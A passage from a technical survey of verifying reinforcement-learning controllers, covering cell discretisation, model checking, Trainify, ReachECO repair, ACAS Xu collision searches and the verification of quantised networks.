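$$l_i' = l_i + \min_{s \in \mathbf{s}} f_i(s,a) \quad\text{and}\quad u_i' = u_i + \max_{s \in \mathbf{s}} f_i(s,a).$$

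These bounds form a box. The verifier widens the box by $\epsilon_i$ on each side to allow for disturbances of up to $\epsilon_i$, then draws an arrow to every cell the widened box touches.

*Learning on Abstract Domains* illustrates this with a car in the cell [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.02] that pushes right. Suppose the resulting box is [0.11, 0.39] × [0.015, 0.025]. Its positions overlap [0, 0.2] and [0.2, 0.4], and its velocities overlap [0, 0.02] and [0.02, 0.04], so the cell has 2 × 2 = 4 successors, including itself.

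That box is assumed for the example; no car in this cell could reach 0.39 in one step. Under Gymnasium's equations, pushing right changes the velocity here by between −0.0015 and −0.0011, because gravity along the slope is stronger than the engine's force. The next velocity lies between −0.0015 and 0.0189, and the next position between −0.0015 and 0.2189. The box formed by these ranges touches three position intervals and two velocity intervals, so there are six successors.

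Two of the six arrows are impossible. A car from this cell can pass position 0.2 only with a positive velocity and fall below 0 only with a negative one, but a box includes every combination of position and velocity within its bounds. Arrows like these can lead to spurious counterexamples.

The soundness theorem states that for every real state in a cell, the cell containing its true next state is among the successors in the model. The state lies within the cell's bounds and its change lies between the minimum and maximum, so the next state is inside the resulting box. The successors are the cells that the box touches, and together they cover it. Applying this at every step shows that each real run follows a path in the model. The proof requires every state in a cell to share one action, which the interval inputs guarantee.

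### Checking temporal properties

*Learning on Abstract Domains* passes the finite model to Spot, a library for linear temporal logic, which has operators such as $G$ ("at every step") and $F$ ("at some step"). The requirement that the car eventually reaches the flag is written $F(p \ge 0.5)$. Spot negates this formula and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the requirement. It then searches for a run of the model that the automaton accepts. If there is none, every run of the model meets the requirement, and so does every real run.

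The verifier counts a statement as true of a cell only if it holds for every state in the cell. This is cautious for what a property requires, but a condition must count as true if it holds for any state in the cell. For example, in the property "if the position is within 0.05 of 0.2, the velocity exceeds 0.02", a cell that lies partly within that range of positions has to count as inside it. Otherwise, the verifier would skip some of the states that the requirement covers.

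| Task | Requirement | Cells visited | Time (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | angle stays within 90° | 1,100 | 2 | proved |
| Pendulum | angular velocity recovers whenever the angle is negative | 1,100 | 2 | not proved |
| Mountain car | velocity above 0.02 near position 0.2 | 1.3 million | 1,164 | proved |
| Mountain car | reaches position 0.5 | 1.3 million | 1,154 | proved |
| Cartpole | position within 2.4, angle within π/15 | 10 million | 14,869 | stopped |
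| Four-car platoon | no collision | 10 million | 21,562 | stopped |

The results for platoon and cartpole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, are partial checks rather than proofs. The search reached its preset limit of 10 million cells before exploring all the cells it had queued, and any of the remaining cells could lead to a failure. The results table still marks both as verified, though a separate column shows that the search was incomplete. Because the search is breadth-first, it rules out failures within some number of steps, but the results give the number of cells, not the number of steps.

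The completed proofs cover only a narrow range of starting states. The mountain car starts at rest between −0.5001 and −0.5, which is one two-thousandth of the range Gymnasium allows. The pendulum starts within 0.01 radians of zero, although the task is to swing it up from anywhere. Accounting for disturbances requires more computation. Allowing an error of 0.0001 in the car's position at every step tripled the number of visited cells to 3.9 million, and the check took about an hour.

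The unproved pendulum requirement may well be true. *Learning on Abstract Domains* attributes the failure to a successor cell that the over-approximation added.

### Choosing the granularity

The effect of cell width on reward depends on the task. *Learning on Abstract Domains* trained each controller ten times at three granularities. For the pendulum, cells 0.01 wide gave about the same reward as cells 0.001 wide. For the mountain car and cartpole, finer cells gave higher rewards. The platoon's rewards fluctuated too much for a clear comparison, because each collision carries a large penalty. At the finest setting, all four controllers eventually matched networks trained on exact states, though the mountain car and the platoon lagged behind during training.

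The recommended method starts with coarse cells and refines them until the reward matches that of an ordinary network. However, a further cartpole experiment, with a limit of one million cells, shows that a grid fine enough to match the reward may still be too coarse for a proof.

| Cell widths (position, velocity, angle, angular velocity) | Angle limit π/15 (about 0.209) | Angle limit 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
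| 0.01, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | violation | violation |
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | violation | proved, 793 s |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 | violation | proved, 456 s |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | stopped | stopped |

The violations are in the finite model and may be spurious. The network trained on the coarsest of these grids already earned nearly as much reward as an ordinary network, but the original requirement could not be proved on any grid. Relaxing the angle limit by about 0.6 degrees made a proof possible, but not every application can accept a looser limit.

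Finer cells can also make a check cheaper. The grid in the third row has ten times as many cells as the one in the second, but the search visited only 350,000 of them instead of 510,000, probably because smaller cells produce smaller boxes. (Each row is also a separately trained network, so the policies themselves may differ.)

The main drawback of discretising before training is that the designer must fix the granularity before anyone knows which property will be hard to prove. Changing it later means retraining the network and redoing every proof.

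### Refining the cells during training

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) moved the choice of granularity into the training loop. The tool of the same name trains a network on coarse cells and model-checks it. If a requirement fails, the tool splits the cells where the failure occurred and continues training on the finer grid. It stops when every requirement passes.

Halving a cell in all $n$ dimensions would produce $2^n$ cells, so Trainify halves only the variables that appear in the requirement. If the car has to reach position 0.45, the cell [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.02] becomes [0, 0.1] × [0, 0.02] and [0.1, 0.2] × [0, 0.02]. This can miss the cause of the failure, because the velocities in a cell still differ by up to 0.02 however narrow the position interval is, and two cars that start in the same cell can move apart by about that much in one step.

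Trainify doesn't check whether a counterexample is spurious, because that would require tracing it back to a real starting state. Jin and colleagues accept the extra rounds of training this causes, and argue that the finer cells improve performance anyway.

They tested 16 combinations of network and requirement on six small control tasks. All 16 passed, although the requirements for cartpole and Tora (a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside) cover only a limited number of steps. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks and gave them to Verisig 2.0, a later version of the tool used for the mountain car proof with real-valued force. Verisig proved 8 of the 16 cases, didn't support six, and was inconclusive on two, so the count is weak evidence of how safe the ordinary networks were. In simulation, which is more informative here, the ordinary networks broke their requirements in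 three of the 16 cases and the Trainify networks in none.

The times below are averages for a single check. Trainify repeats the check after each round of training.

| Task | Hidden layers | Trainify network (s) | Ordinary network, Verisig 2.0 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car reaches the top | 2 × 16 | 26.8 | 45.5 |
| Mountain car reaches the top | 2 × 200 | 29.1 | 3,709 |
| B1, a two-variable system, reaches its target | 2 × 20 | 89.0 | 4.6 |
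| B1 reaches its target | 2 × 100 | 66 | 28.2 |
| Tora stays in bounds | 3 × 100 | 1,132 | 1,271 |
| Tora stays in bounds | 3 × 200 | 1,242 | 6,829 |

Trainify's times hardly depend on the size of the network. On B1, though, Verisig was faster.

Trainify finds the bounds of each box with a numerical optimiser from a library such as SciPy. The optimiser can stop at a local optimum and return a box that is too small, which can make the proof unsound. The paper's worked example contains such a box. It gives 0.0165 as the highest next velocity for the mountain car cell above, but a car at position 0.2 with velocity 0.02 continues at 0.0189. This may just be a slip in the text, and both values fall in the same cell. For a safety case, interval arithmetic with outward rounding would be better.

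Splitting a cell lets the network choose different actions in the two halves, but doesn't steer it away from the unsafe action. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) make this criticism in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* and propose Reintrainer, which changes the reward instead of the cells. Reintrainer searches for the strictest version of a requirement that the network already meets. If an output has to stay above 0 and the network only guarantees that it stays above −5, the gap is 5. Reintrainer then adjusts the reward during training according to how badly each action violates the requirement, and repeats the process until the proof succeeds.

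In Yang and colleagues' comparison, Reintrainer's networks met all six requirements, while Trainify's networks and those from ordinary training failed the same three. This doesn't refute Trainify's proofs, because several of the requirements were new. For the mountain car, for instance, Trainify had proved that the car reaches the top, whereas Yang and colleagues used a step-wise property that the car must not accelerate left when it is moving right at high speed in the valley.

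The rewards are harder to reconcile. Jin and colleagues report −131 for Trainify on the pendulum, against −133 for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues used a larger network and measured −329 for Trainify with the original training settings and −355 with their own, against −143 for ordinary training. The loss of reward from training on cells evidently depends a lot on the set-up. Reintrainer avoids this loss by giving the network exact states, but the verifier then has to analyse the network itself.

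Counterexamples can also guide a learner that works on discretised states. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) builds a finite model of what the learner has explored and extracts a small part that leads to failures. The learner then trains offline on recorded steps from that part, with penalties for actions that may lead to failure. The method is meant to reduce failures during learning, not to verify the finished policy.

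### A linear rule in each cell

When each cell has a single action, a real-valued action jumps whenever the state crosses a border, even where the best action changes smoothly. Sensor noise near a border can make the controller switch back and forth between actions. Noise that leaves the measured state in the same cell has no effect, and Jin and colleagues found that moderate noise reduced reward less for their networks than for ordinary ones.

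In 2023, Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, replaced the constant action with a linear rule. The network still receives only the cell, but outputs coefficients, and the action is

$$a = b + c_1x_1 + \dots + c_nx_n,$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the exact state. The verifier runs the network once per cell to read off the coefficients. It can then discard the network and pass the linear rules to Flow*, an existing tool that computes reachable sets for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches.

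Linear rules need far fewer cells to reach the same reward. Cartpole needed 16 instead of 254, and B2, another two-variable system, needed 4 instead of 100. The action still jumps between cells, but the jumps can be small. In an example with four cells that meet at the origin, the action is −0.17 when both variables are just below zero and −0.30 when both are just above it.

LinCon verified all 26 test cases, compared with 20 for Polar, a verifier for ordinary networks, and 9 for Verisig 2.0. LinCon was up to 438 times faster than Verisig on a single processor core, taking 3.29 seconds instead of 1,443. Its largest speedup was 58-fold over Verisig on 20 cores and 55-fold over Polar, though some speedups were below twofold. These figures compare different policies, so they measure how much easier a linear rule is to verify than a deep network, not how much better LinCon would handle the same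 network.

LinCon's most impressive figures are for the 12-variable quadrotor, which it verified over 15 steps in 1,054 seconds, while the other two tools completed only two steps within two hours. However, the quadrotor's controller used a single cell, with one linear rule for each of the three actions and 39 numbers in total, so the result doesn't show how well a grid works in 12 dimensions.

### Repairing single cells

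Retraining after a failed proof may fix one cell and spoil others. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) leaves the network unchanged and overrides its action in selected cells. Its method, ReachECO, starts with a forward search that is more precise than the one in *Learning on Abstract Domains*. When a box reaches only part of a cell, the search continues only from that part. In the mountain car example, it would continue from positions 0.2 to 0.2189 instead of 0.2 to 0.4. The policy can therefore use coarse cells while the proof uses finer boxes. The search also covers the motion between decisions.

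When a box leads to a failure, ReachECO looks for another action there. If none helps, it goes back one step and looks for actions that keep the system safe for one step longer. For the car that approached a wall at 6 metres per second, no action at 2 metres prevents the crash, so the search returns to 8 metres, where braking still works. A solver then chooses one action per cell, satisfying all the constraints found so far while staying close to the original policy, and the forward search resumes.

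If ReachECO returns a controller, that controller is provably safe for the stated time. The procedure always ends, but it may return "unknown". If it tries every action, and some way of assigning one action to each cell is provably safe with the same boxes, it will find a safe controller.

Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise controllers that have to avoid hitting a slower car in front. The proofs hold for unlimited time and cover about 96% of the states, up to a distance of 100, from which a car that is closing in can still avoid a crash. Repair and proof took 19 seconds on average. The repair changed 13% of the cells, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. But trying 11 actions at each step was too slow for this range of starting states, so the search tried only full braking, which works when the designer already knows the safe response.

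When ReachECO was also given the states that make a crash unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8% of the cells. Fine-tuning the same kind of controller on its failures and rechecking it took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the cells.

A second car controller, which steers in two dimensions, had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the proof failed at the third step. After ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, the proof succeeded. The first proof attempt may have failed because of rare failures that the simulations missed, or because of spurious ones.

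The repaired controllers are Differentiable Weightless Controllers, digital circuits made of small lookup tables. For each state variable, the circuit receives only which thresholds in a list the value exceeds. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, trained them on five simulated robots, with 63 thresholds per variable. The controllers' median reward was close to or above that of ordinary networks on four robots, including a humanoid (6,100 against 6,200), but well below it on the two-legged HalfCheetah (7,500 against 11,500). Controllers with coarse inputs can therefore perform well on quite complex tasks.

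None of those robots has a safety proof. Even the one-legged Hopper, with 11 observed variables, has more than $10^{19}$ cells at this granularity, and a proof is feasible only if the controlled robot stays within a tiny fraction of them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) lists this combinatorial growth as a limit of discrete abstractions, along with the assumption that a discrete model can represent the environment faithfully. Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO only on systems with relatively few variables, and call scaling it up the most important open challenge. ReachECO also can't repair a cell whose two halves need different actions. The designer has to split such a cell, as Trainify does.

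## Rounding the inputs of a trained network: the ACAS Xu aircraft system

Instead of retraining a finished network on cells, a designer can leave its weights unchanged and round each state to the middle of its cell just before the network receives it. A verifier then needs to run the network only once per cell, as with a network trained on cells. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Its policy was originally a table and later a set of networks. Rounding the networks' inputs made the policy something like a table again, which allowed two researchers to check it.

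### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of systems that detect an approaching aircraft and advise a manoeuvre. ACAS Xa, for crewed aircraft, advises climbs and descents, and ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, also advises turns. Once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five turn advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The choice depends on the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

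The designers wrote this as a Markov decision process and solved it by dynamic programming. The method fills in the same kind of table as Q-learning, but the program already has the transition probabilities $T$, so it needs no trial runs. It sweeps through the table and updates every entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Strictly speaking, ACAS Xu did not come from reinforcement learning. But its policy has the same form as one that did, and verification doesn't depend on how the policy was produced.

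*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw table at hundreds of gigabytes. A version thinned out by a factor of about 180 still exceeds 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table's scores, which cut the size by a factor of about 1,000. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

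These networks became a standard test for verification tools, mostly for step-wise properties. One such property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the own aircraft. According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), 34 of the 45 networks violate it, one of them on at least 2.35% of the inputs the property covers. Another property requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) checks this by computing, one region at a time, exactly which inputs produce a forbidden output, and can stop at the first region that contains any. But a network can satisfy this property by turning the wrong way, so neither property shows whether the aircraft will collide.

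### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took on the closed-loop question for the networks' whole operating range. The own aircraft flies at 100 to 1,200 ft/s, the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s, and they start more than 60,760 ft apart (10 nautical miles). They must never come within 500 ft of each other horizontally while they have no vertical separation. The analysis makes several idealised assumptions:

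- The intruder flies straight ahead at constant speed.
- The own aircraft also keeps its speed. It follows every advisory at once, turning at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or not at all.
- The sensors are perfect.
- Either the aircraft stay at the same altitude throughout, or the time to loss of vertical separation counts down steadily.
- A collision counts only if the aircraft are too close at one of the once-a-second checks.

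The first three make the system's job easier, so a collision even under them is a serious finding. The last one weakens any proof of safety, because two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 ft/s each close 2,400 ft between checks and can pass through the unsafe circle, which is 1,000 ft across, without being recorded. Bak and Tran point out that slightly enlarged sets could cover the time between checks, but they analyse the simpler version.

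The search runs backwards in time because collisions take up little space. If the cells are 500 ft wide, four of them cover the unsafe circle. A forward search would have to start all around a circle with a radius of 60,760 ft, whose circumference is more than 750 cells long.

The program first divides the unsafe states into partitions. Only relative position and heading matter, so it places the intruder at the origin, flying east. That leaves 4 squares for the position of the own aircraft, 11 bands of 100 ft/s for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, and 240 bands of 1.5 degrees for the own heading. With five possible previous advisories and two vertical cases, this gives

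$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

partitions, which the program can check independently of each other.

For each partition, it then computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. If the own aircraft turns at a fixed rate $\omega$, its velocity components obey

$$\dot v_x = -\omega v_y, \qquad \dot v_y = \omega v_x,$$

and these equations are linear. The state one second earlier is therefore $e^{-A_\omega}x$, where $x$ is the present state and $A_\omega$ is the matrix of the equations of motion. A linear map turns a set with flat faces into another set with flat faces, so the program gets the exact predecessors instead of a box around them. (The starting sets are slightly too large, because a band of speeds and headings has curved edges and the program encloses it in a five-cornered polygon.)

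Suppose the own aircraft is flying west at 100 to 200 ft/s, the intruder is flying east at 1,000 to 1,100 ft/s, and the intruder has just passed it and is now 0 to 500 ft to its east. The last advisory was "clear of conflict". One second earlier, the intruder was 600 to 1,300 ft to the west. That range overlaps two cells, with midpoints 750 and 1,250 ft to the west.

Next, the program checks whether the network advises "clear of conflict" at the rounded states, as it must have for the encounter to happen this way. The active network depends on the previous advisory, which the program hasn't yet determined, so it tries all five networks. Where a network gives a different advisory, the own aircraft would have turned, so the program discards that part of the set. If the network gives the required advisory at every rounded state, the program carries the whole set back another second. Otherwise,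 it splits the set along the cell borders and follows each remaining piece.

The search continues until no predecessors are left, which clears the partition, or until a rounded predecessor lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, which means the rounded system has a path from a permitted start to a collision. The program then picks a starting point from that predecessor and replays the encounter with the original, unrounded networks. If the aircraft collide again, the counterexample is real. If they don't, the program halves one of the three rounding steps, alternating between position, speed and heading, and repeats the search.

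At the first setting, the rounded policy amounts to a table with roughly 66 billion rows across the 45 networks. The backward search looks up only the rows that could lead to a collision.

### Four collisions and a narrow proof

Bak and Tran wanted to prove the system safe, but the search usually found a collision in less than a minute at the coarsest setting, and replaying the encounter with the original networks confirmed it. They published four encounters in detail.

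| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | same | turned as soon as the intruder was in range, collided anyway |
| 114 | 1,100 | same | turned back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | converging | kept turning right until the end |
| 111 | 390 | same | switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

Bak and Tran attribute the first collision to the low speed of the own aircraft, and suggest that a longer detection range might prevent it. From their trace, the right turn also appears to be a cause. When the turn begins, the own aircraft is still about 6,200 ft from the intruder's flight path, and the turn brings it to that path just as the intruder arrives. A steady weak left turn from the same moment would have kept the two aircraft about 2,700 ft apart.

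The second encounter is worse, because the system creates the danger. The intruder approaches from behind, and the own aircraft is already about 2,200 ft to the side of the intruder's path and moving away from it. If the own aircraft flew straight on, the intruder would pass more than 4,000 ft away. Instead, the network turns the own aircraft right for almost a minute, until the two are 254 ft apart. Developers usually judge such systems by simulating many encounters with and without them and comparing the number of collisions, but a system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

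In the fourth encounter, the advisory switches when the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers, which are as far apart as two bearings can be. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes many of the errors in networks they trained for a similar system. They propose replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which don't jump.

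A proof did succeed for own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. Bak and Tran used finer cells, 250 ft wide in position and 50 ft/s in speed. This gave 16 × 4 × 24 × 240 × 5 × 2, or about 3.7 million, partitions, and the check took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The collision at 964 ft/s is just below this speed range. Its final distance is 498.5 ft, only 1.5 ft under the 500 ft limit.

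The proved range is of little practical use. A speed of 1,000 ft/s is about 592 knots, and Christensen and colleagues report that the ACAS Xu standard covers ground speeds up to 600 knots. Nearly all of the proof therefore applies to aircraft flying faster than the standard covers.

Random simulation alone would have been misleading about which encounters are dangerous. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each vertical case, under the same assumptions. At equal altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With converging altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million encounters. In the equal-altitude collisions, the own aircraft was typically slow and the intruder fast. The own aircraft's speed never exceeded 452 ft/s in these collisions, whereas the backward search found one at 882 ft/s. The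 gap was even wider for converging altitudes, where the own aircraft's highest speed in a collision was 343 ft/s in simulation and 964 ft/s in the search.

### What the two theorems cover

Bak and Tran's first theorem is that the rounded system is safe if the search clears every partition. To see why, suppose the rounded system had a collision, with its final state in some partition. The state one second earlier would lie in the set of predecessors, and the network would give the required advisory for the rounded version of that state, so the search would keep it. The same holds for every earlier second back to the start, where the search would have reported the collision instead of clearing that partition.

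Bak and Tran's second theorem is that repeated halving ends either with a proof that a rounded system is safe or with a collision found in the original system. They call this completeness, but a rounded system can be safe even when the original is not. A coarse rounding may happen to change the advisories that lead to a collision. The program then proves the rounded system safe and stops without finding the collision in the original.

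A proof for the rounded system therefore applies only to an aircraft whose software rounds inputs in the same way. Bak and Tran round positions along axes that follow the intruder's heading, so a program that rounded distance and bearing instead would be a different policy, even if it used similar widths. They expect rounding to reduce performance only slightly, but they don't measure how often it changes an advisory.

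The theorem's guarantee of a result also varies in strength. If all the starting states in a small ball receive the same advisories and end in a collision, halving the cells will eventually expose these collisions. For isolated collisions, the guarantee relies on there being only finitely many 32-bit numbers. The halving must therefore end, but it may have to continue down to the last bit.

Like COOL-MC, the method only needs to run the network, whatever its size or architecture, and the verifier can use the same arithmetic as the aircraft. This avoids a known weakness of network verifiers, whose own rounding errors can invalidate a proof. Numerical errors are still possible when the program computes the predecessor sets with matrix exponentials and linear programming, so a safety case would have to show that these errors cannot make it miss a thin slice of states.

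### Forward searches on the same problem

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had already used a forward search to verify HorizontalCAS, a simpler open-source system modelled on an early version of ACAS Xu. The aircraft it protects always flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. Its table has 21.8 million states, and 40 networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, reproduce the table's advisories 97.9% of the time.

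They left the networks unrounded and built a finite model of cells around them, as they had done for the mountain car. The model has 74.1 million cells. For each cell, the verifier ReluVal had to determine whether each of the 40 networks could give each of the five advisories anywhere in that cell. These 14.8 billion queries took 227 hours of processor time.

The proof succeeded for an intruder that flies straight and an own aircraft that turns at exactly the advised rate. It guarantees that the two aircraft are at least 1,046 ft apart at every check, for unlimited time. The gaps between checks are harmless here because the distance can change by at most 385 ft in a second at these speeds.

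Small changes to the assumptions broke the proof. It failed as soon as the turn rates could vary slightly, and it held for a variation of 0.2 degrees per second only after Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to give more alerts. It also failed for two aircraft of equal speed. With position errors of up to 5% of the distance, ReluVal took about 100 times as long, and many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the modelled aircraft could keep switching between the two until it collided. These failures may be spurious because they occur in an over-approximation.

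Bak and Tran ran their method on the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds and proved all 38,400 partitions of the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds. This is over 13,000 times faster than Julian and Kochenderfer's proof in elapsed time, but Bak and Tran used a server with 128 virtual processors, so the saving in processor time may be closer to a factor of 100. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof applies to networks that receive exact rather than rounded states. Their method can also account for sensor errors and imprecise turns, although the proof then fails.

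The other forward study, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020), analyses the actual ACAS Xu networks at every instant, including the time between advisories. It computes boxes that provably contain the aircraft's motion, and bounds each network's outputs over a box of inputs. Its model is also more realistic in allowing the controller up to a second to compute, so an advisory takes effect a second after the measurement it is based on.

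In return, Clavière and colleagues narrowed the scenario. They fixed the speeds and ended the analysis after 20 seconds. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so the analysis needs only 5 of the 45 networks. The sensors detect the intruder at 8,000 ft, which leaves about six seconds to react in a head-on encounter at these speeds.

| Study | Own and intruder speed (ft/s) | Inputs to the networks | Search | Moments covered |
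|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer (HorizontalCAS) | 200 and 185 | exact | forward | once a second |
| Clavière and colleagues (ACAS Xu) | 700 and 600 | exact | forward | all |
| Bak and Tran (ACAS Xu) | 100–1,200 and 0–1,200 | rounded | backward | once a second |

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) is a later analysis of the networks in the related vertical system. It first proves, without reference to any network, that the aircraft stays safe for any number of steps if each decision meets a certain condition. It then checks the networks against that condition and finds an unsafe advisory.

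### The standardised system and its tables

None of these collisions shows that the standardised ACAS Xu is unsafe, because the networks in Bak and Tran's study imitate an early prototype of its tables. Standards bodies have since published requirements for ACAS Xu (DO-386 in the United States, December 2020), and *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) cites a separate standard, DO-396, for a variant called ACAS sXu. Christensen and colleagues still describe networks as a proposed way to fit the tables into existing aircraft computers.

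The research versions are also much smaller than the real system. HorizontalCAS has one speed per aircraft, whereas the standard requires all speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table for the full range would have 1.2 billion states for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of separation, compared with 53,792 in their table.

They propose to certify such a system with a Safety Net, which combines a network with a table of corrections. After training, a program runs the network at every point of the original grid and stores the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point and looks for a stored correction, running the network only if there is none. By construction, the result agrees with the original table at every grid point.

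For HorizontalCAS, the networks alone were right at 99.65% of the grid points, and the whole Safety Net takes up 4.76 MiB. For VerticalCAS, the corresponding vertical system, the figures are 97.77% and 222.83 MiB. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB they give for ACAS X in table form, but that table covers many more states. A plain table for the same grid is a fairer comparison. The Safety Net only ever returns the best advisory at a grid point, and a list with one byte per point would do the same without any network. The list would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS, which has 40 × 53,792 (about 2.15 million) grid points, and about 35 MiB for VerticalCAS.

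A network might still save memory on the full-size system if its errors stay rare, but the demonstration doesn't show this. The demonstration also discards the scores of the other advisories. Julian and Kochenderfer note that ACAS X uses these scores to choose an advisory when there are several intruders.

More importantly, a Safety Net that agrees with the table will steer the aircraft into a collision whenever the table does, and Christensen and colleagues don't check for collisions. Their system does meet the condition that Bak and Tran's proof depends on, because it rounds its inputs in flight. A backward search could therefore give a guarantee for the policy that actually runs, but the program would have to handle cells with curved borders, because this grid uses distance and bearing.

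Rounding to grid points also differs from the original design, which interpolates between them. Another group built an earlier Safety Net that avoided rounding. According to Christensen and colleagues, it used a network verifier to check 304,000 whole boxes of inputs and stored the table's advisory for each box where the verifier could not confirm the network's output. That guarantee also holds between grid points, but the group restricted it to one pair of speeds and to aircraft at the same altitude.

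### Rounding the weights instead

Quantisation rounds the numbers inside the network, so a proof for the original network doesn't carry over to the quantised one. For example, a neuron with weight 0.34 and input 3 produces 1.02, which exceeds a threshold of 1. Rounding the weight to 0.3 lowers the output to 0.9, below the threshold. If that threshold separates "turn" from "don't turn", the aircraft behaves differently.

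A verifier that wants an exact answer has to model the rounding itself. In Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, a neuron in a quantised network computes

$$y = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(2^N - 1,\ \left\lfloor 2^{-k}\left(\textstyle\sum_j w_j x_j + b\right)\right\rfloor\right)\right),$$

where the $w_j$ and $b$ are whole numbers, the factor $2^{-k}$ scales the sum down, and the outer terms cut off values that don't fit into $N$ bits. An ordinary neuron of the common ReLU type has just two cases. Its output is either zero or equal to its input, and once a verifier has fixed the case for every neuron, the rest is a linear problem that standard software solves quickly. The quantised neuron is a staircase. With eight bits it has 256 levels, so there are up to 256 cases where there used to be two.

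Henzinger and colleagues also proved that quantisation can make verification harder in principle. Verifying an ordinary ReLU network against linear requirements is NP-complete, so finding a counterexample may take exponentially long, but checking one is quick. For quantised networks, with requirements that can refer to individual bits, the problem is PSPACE-hard, and no one knows whether a proposed answer can always be checked quickly.

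*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) showed that quantisation does not always make verification harder, although many readers had drawn that conclusion from the earlier result. For a network that is already quantised, the problem is NP-complete with either kind of requirement. It is in NP because one can quickly run the network on a guessed input and check the output. Verification is harder only when the requirements refer to individual bits and the bit width is part of the problem description. A width of one million bits takes only a few characters to write down, but an input of that width is a million bits long, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the description. A controller with 8-bit arithmetic avoids this because its bit width is fixed. In practice the staircase remains the main obstacle.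 Henzinger and colleagues made exact checks up to 1,000 times faster, but on image classifiers rather than controllers.

In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) trained controllers for five simulated robots with the weights and inputs already rounded, so that the networks could adapt to the rounding. Two bits per weight were enough to match ordinary networks on three robots, and three bits were enough on the other two. The inputs needed more precision, between three and eight bits per variable. They suggest this is because coarse inputs make similar sensor readings indistinguishable, while later layers spread the information over many neurons. The quantised controllers handled sensor noise at least as well as ordinary ones, and on a small programmable chip they computed an action within microseconds.

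These experiments measure reward, speed and robustness to noise, but don't prove safety. For a proof, coarse inputs are more useful than coarse weights. If a controller's inputs can take only a manageable number of combinations, a verifier can run the deployed integer arithmetic on each one, and the staircase no longer matters. This is why Kresse and colleagues could verify and repair digital-circuit controllers. Kresse and Lampert's Hopper controller uses six bits for each of its 11 inputs, which still leaves far too many combinations to run one by one.

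## Building a finite model around an unchanged network

Rounding a network's inputs simplifies the proof, but it changes the policy. To keep the network unchanged, a designer can use cells only for the proof, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for the mountain car and HorizontalCAS. The network may then choose different actions at different points in the same cell, so the finite model has to include all of those actions.

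Those two models only show whether a failure is possible. If part of the system is random, the model also needs probabilities that hold for every state in a cell.

### Controllers whose actions can fail

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents MOSAIC, which computes an upper bound on the probability that a controller fails within $k$ steps. The network picks one action from a finite list. The equations of motion are known and deterministic, and the randomness comes from faults. In the experiments, every action is "sticky", meaning that the system executes it twice in the same step with probability 0.2.

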